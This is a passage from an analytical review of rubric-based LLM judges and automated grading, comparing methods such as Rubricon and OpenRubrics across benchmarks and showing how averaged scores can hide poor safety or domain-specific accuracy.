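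The test isn't strong evidence for specialised training either. The 16.5-point gain combines the effects of the science data and of learning to write and apply rubrics in general. Testing a version trained only on OpenRubrics' general data would separate the two. One of the 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 scored 66.9, only 1.4 points below the specialised judge. Training another model with the specialised judge raised that model's HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, while training it with the best rival judge raised the score to 22.7.

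### Six methods on five benchmarks

Tkachenko and colleagues' average for Rubricon combines four benchmarks with expert rubrics, and the results vary a lot between them. ProfBench covers finance, consulting and physics, PRBench covers finance and law, and ACE covers everyday matters such as shopping and DIY. The first four columns of figures give the correlation with expert scores, and the last gives accuracy on RubricBench's general preferences:

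| Method | ProfBench (28 tasks) | ACE (80) | PRBench (656) | HealthBench (1,704) | RubricBench (1,147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 59.8% |
| RRD | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 58.7% |
| Coding agent | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 59.3% |
| QSRG with context | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 52.4% |
| QSRG | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 52.9% |
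| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 57.5% |

On general preferences, OpenRubrics is 2.3 points behind Rubricon, and each figure has a standard error of almost 2 points. On PRBench, its correlation is 0.071, compared with 0.516 for Rubricon. A developer who chose a generator by its RubricBench accuracy would not have expected such a large gap on PRBench.

The figures in the accuracy column are also not fully comparable, because they exclude close calls, which differ between methods. OpenRubrics gave a verdict that counted in 62% of comparisons, and the coding agent did so in 46%. Like Support Vector Rubrics, OpenRubrics may also have benefited from shared labelling habits, since its training sources include HelpSteer2, an earlier collection in the same series as HelpSteer3.

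Benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so a method's raw scores can't show which domain it handles best. Rubricon received experts' step-by-step reasoning for PRBench but only an example answer for HealthBench, so its higher score on PRBench doesn't mean it handles law better than medicine. The expert rubrics in ACE average about seven criteria, which leaves more room for ties.

Dividing each score by the best method's score on the same benchmark roughly corrects for differences in difficulty. By this measure, OpenRubrics reaches 72% of Rubricon's correlation on ACE, 48% on ProfBench, 31% on HealthBench and 14% on PRBench. PRBench was Rubricon's best benchmark, so general difficulty can't explain why it was OpenRubrics' worst. Liu and colleagues list no training sources in finance or law, the fields PRBench covers, whereas ACE's consumer questions resemble ordinary chat.

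Part of the gap comes from the sample answers and expert material that Rubricon was given and OpenRubrics wasn't. The same context raised QSRG's correlation from 0.226 to 0.353 on PRBench and from 0.172 to 0.279 on HealthBench. Even without context, QSRG did much better than OpenRubrics on PRBench. QSRG's generator is a larger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data either.

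All six methods also use the same judge, GPT-5 mini. Tkachenko and colleagues compared its verdicts with experts' on more than 3,400 ProfBench items and found a kappa of 0.58. Three larger or newer models scored about the same. But those items cover finance, consulting and physics, and GPT-5 mini could be less reliable on medical criteria. Random mistakes would lower every method's correlation on HealthBench, making medicine look harder for generators than it is. Consistent mistakes can raise the correlations, because a judge that is too generous to long answers will favour the same answers under both rubrics.

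Chen and colleagues repeated GenRubric's test with other judges and report that their main conclusions held, but regrading can't reveal errors the judges share.

### Moving instructions between domains

Yue and colleagues tested transfer more directly by giving the judge instructions that Eval-Skill had learned in a different domain. The table covers five categories they grouped as chat-related. Each figure is the percentage change from Qwen3-8B's accuracy without instructions, so +23.2 means a rise from 52.2% to 64.3%. "RB" stands for RewardBench.

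| Tested on | From RB chat | From RB hard chat | From RM-Bench chat | From RB 2 factuality | From RB 2 focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB chat | −0.8 | −13.3 | −4.5 | −9.0 | −14.2 |
| RB hard chat | −0.4 | +12.5 | +4.1 | +5.9 | +1.7 |
| RM-Bench chat | −7.8 | +12.3 | +11.1 | +11.1 | −5.4 |
| RB 2 factuality | −6.7 | −0.7 | +13.8 | +23.2 | −21.3 |
| RB 2 focus | −2.2 | +3.1 | −9.7 | −7.7 | +8.3 |

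Instructions borrowed from another category lowered accuracy in 13 of the 20 cases, even though Yue and colleagues had picked these categories because they were similar. In the worst case, instructions for judging focus cut accuracy on factuality from 52.2% to about 41%. The two categories can conflict because a false answer may stick more closely to the question than a true one.

Some domains did share a standard, since factuality instructions worked as well on RM-Bench's chat questions as instructions learned from those questions. The row for ordinary chat may understate transfer, because the judge was already 94.4% accurate without instructions and had little room to improve.

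Transfer was much better among three sets of reasoning and mathematics questions, probably because all three mainly require a correct solution. All six transfers between them raised accuracy, by 10% to 32%. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions, instructions learned from RewardBench raised accuracy by 32%, while those learned from the RM-Bench questions themselves raised it by 17%. So 100 cases from the right domain aren't always the best source of instructions.

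These tests can't show what happens between dissimilar domains, since Yue and colleagues moved instructions only within each group. Safety was in neither group.

Yue and colleagues also tried a single set of instructions for all of JudgeBench, which mixes general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Stronger judges improved, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B didn't, and sometimes got slightly worse. They think the smaller models had trouble following the instructions, which had separate branches for different kinds of question. A judge can therefore do badly in a mixed setting even when the instructions cover every domain in it.

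### School answers in new subjects and languages

Research on marking students' short answers offers some of the clearest examples of these designs. The rubrics usually describe what earns each score, such as 0, 1 or 2, and the model picks the level that fits. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model, RUSPAN, that takes the question, a sample solution, the student's answer and all the level descriptions together as input.

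SciEntsBank, one of the benchmarks used to test RUSPAN, has separate tests for unseen questions and unseen subject domains. A version of RUSPAN built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the score levels) of 74.7 on unseen questions and 74.1 on unseen domains. Changing the subject made almost no difference when the score levels and marking conventions stayed the same.

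Changing the whole benchmark made a large difference. The next table compares RUSPAN models trained on each benchmark's own data with models trained only on three other benchmarks, all in English:

| Test benchmark | Language and levels | Trained on its own data | Trained on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTUDIO | English, 3 | 89.8 | 66.5 |
| ALICE-LP | German, 3 | 69.6 | 53.9 |
| PT-ASAG | Portuguese, 4 | 68.3 | 41.3 |

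The drop on ALICE-LP is the easiest to interpret, because its test questions were new to both models. On the other two benchmarks, the model trained on the benchmark's own data had already seen answers to the same questions, which exaggerates the loss. PT-ASAG also changes the language, the number of levels and the marking conventions at once. Translating its answers into English and rerunning the test would show how much of the loss comes from the language.

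The layout of the rubric affected performance. In the standard model, the representation of each level depends on the levels listed before it. When Sun and colleagues made the model process each level separately and from the same starting position, the PT-ASAG score rose from 41.3 to 48.2. Three other base models gained about 11 to 13 points. The standard version had apparently learned something about how the training rubrics were arranged that did not help with a four-level rubric.

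They also compared rubrics written by people with rubrics from GPT-4o mini, using four versions of RUSPAN on each of two smaller base models. On ALICE-LP's unseen questions, the generated rubrics did worse in seven of the eight comparisons, and the average loss across all eight was 1.6 points. On ASAP-SAS, where the test contains new answers to questions from the training data, the results were mixed and the average loss was about 0.2 points. The difference makes sense because a model trained on hundreds of marked answers to a question hardly needs the rubric, while on a new question the rubric is its main guide to what the markers wanted.

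A loss of 1.6 points is small, and each comparison is based on a single training run. But with generated rubrics, RUSPAN averaged 62.9 and 63.6 on the unseen questions, about the same as a plain classifier with no rubric (63.1 and 64.2). With human rubrics, RUSPAN averaged 64.3 and 65.4. The generated rubrics therefore gave no measurable gain over the classifier, though the classifier is a different kind of model.

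One question asks students which scientific questions occur to them about the colours and patterns of guppies. Under the human rubric, the score depends mostly on how many they give. No scientific question earns 0, one earns 1, and two or more earn 2, provided that they concern variation between individuals or sexes. A generator could not tell from the question that the teachers were counting, and the generated rubric instead rewards precision and a deep understanding of ideas such as genetic variation. A student with two simple but valid questions would get full marks from the teachers but could easily lose a mark under the generated rubric.

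### The same rubric with a different judge

A rubric may also fail to carry over from one judge to another. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report that Siro and colleagues' *GER-Eval* (2026) found rubrics written by language models to be consistent within one model but considerably different across models. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to generate rubrics once and use them with every model.

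That conclusion seems too strong. Inconsistency across models is a good reason not to compare scores from different judges, but it doesn't show that a judge does best with its own rubrics. Qwen3-8B did better with rubrics from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash than with its own. Eval-Skill's instructions also brought similar gains when Yue and colleagues used them with other judges, much as Support Vector Rubrics' criteria had carried over.

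To find out whether a rubric depends on its judge, an experimenter can have every judge apply every model's rubrics. With two models and invented accuracies, the results might be:

| Rubric written by | Applied by model A | Applied by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 60% |
| Model B | 65% | 70% |

Each model does better with its own rubrics here, which would support the survey's warning. If model B had scored 60% with both sets of rubrics, it would simply be a weaker judge. A test with only model A's rubrics couldn't distinguish these explanations, because in both cases accuracy falls from 75% to 60% when model B replaces model A.

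### Averages that hide a failing domain

Even a well-designed test can conceal a failure if it reports only an average. If a share $p$ of the questions concern safety, and a judge's accuracy is $s$ on those and $a$ on the rest, its overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-p)\,a + p\,s$$

A fall in safety accuracy lowers the average by only $p$ times as much. Safety makes up 7% of RubricBench, so on a test with the same mix, two invented judges could look like this:

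| Judge | Other questions (93%) | Safety (7%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Second | 89.5% | 25.0% | 85.0% |

The second judge gets three-quarters of the safety questions wrong, but a gain of 4.5 points on the other questions fully offsets this in the average. If safety questions made up 2% of the test, the same 60-point drop would lower the average by only 1.2 points, which most readers would take for noise.

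Giving every domain equal weight helps, but it isn't enough. RewardBench 2's average, as Yue and colleagues calculate it, gives safety a fifth of the total. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics, Qwen3-8B had the same average as it had with no rubric at all, 57.0%. The results by category are very different:

| Category | No rubric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 30.0% | 41.1% | +11.1 |
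| Mathematics | 59.0% | 62.7% | +3.6 |
| Focus | 74.4% | 77.4% | +3.0 |
| Factuality | 52.2% | 50.5% | −1.7 |
| Safety | 69.6% | 53.4% | −16.2 |

The rubrics made the judge better at checking explicit instructions and much worse at safety, but these effects are not visible in the average.

The choice of weights can also change how good a method looks. OpenRubrics' average correlation in Rubricon's comparison is 0.167 if each benchmark counts equally, but 0.112 if each task counts equally, because most of the tasks are medical. A law firm relying on either average would overestimate the method's correlation on finance and law, which is 0.071.
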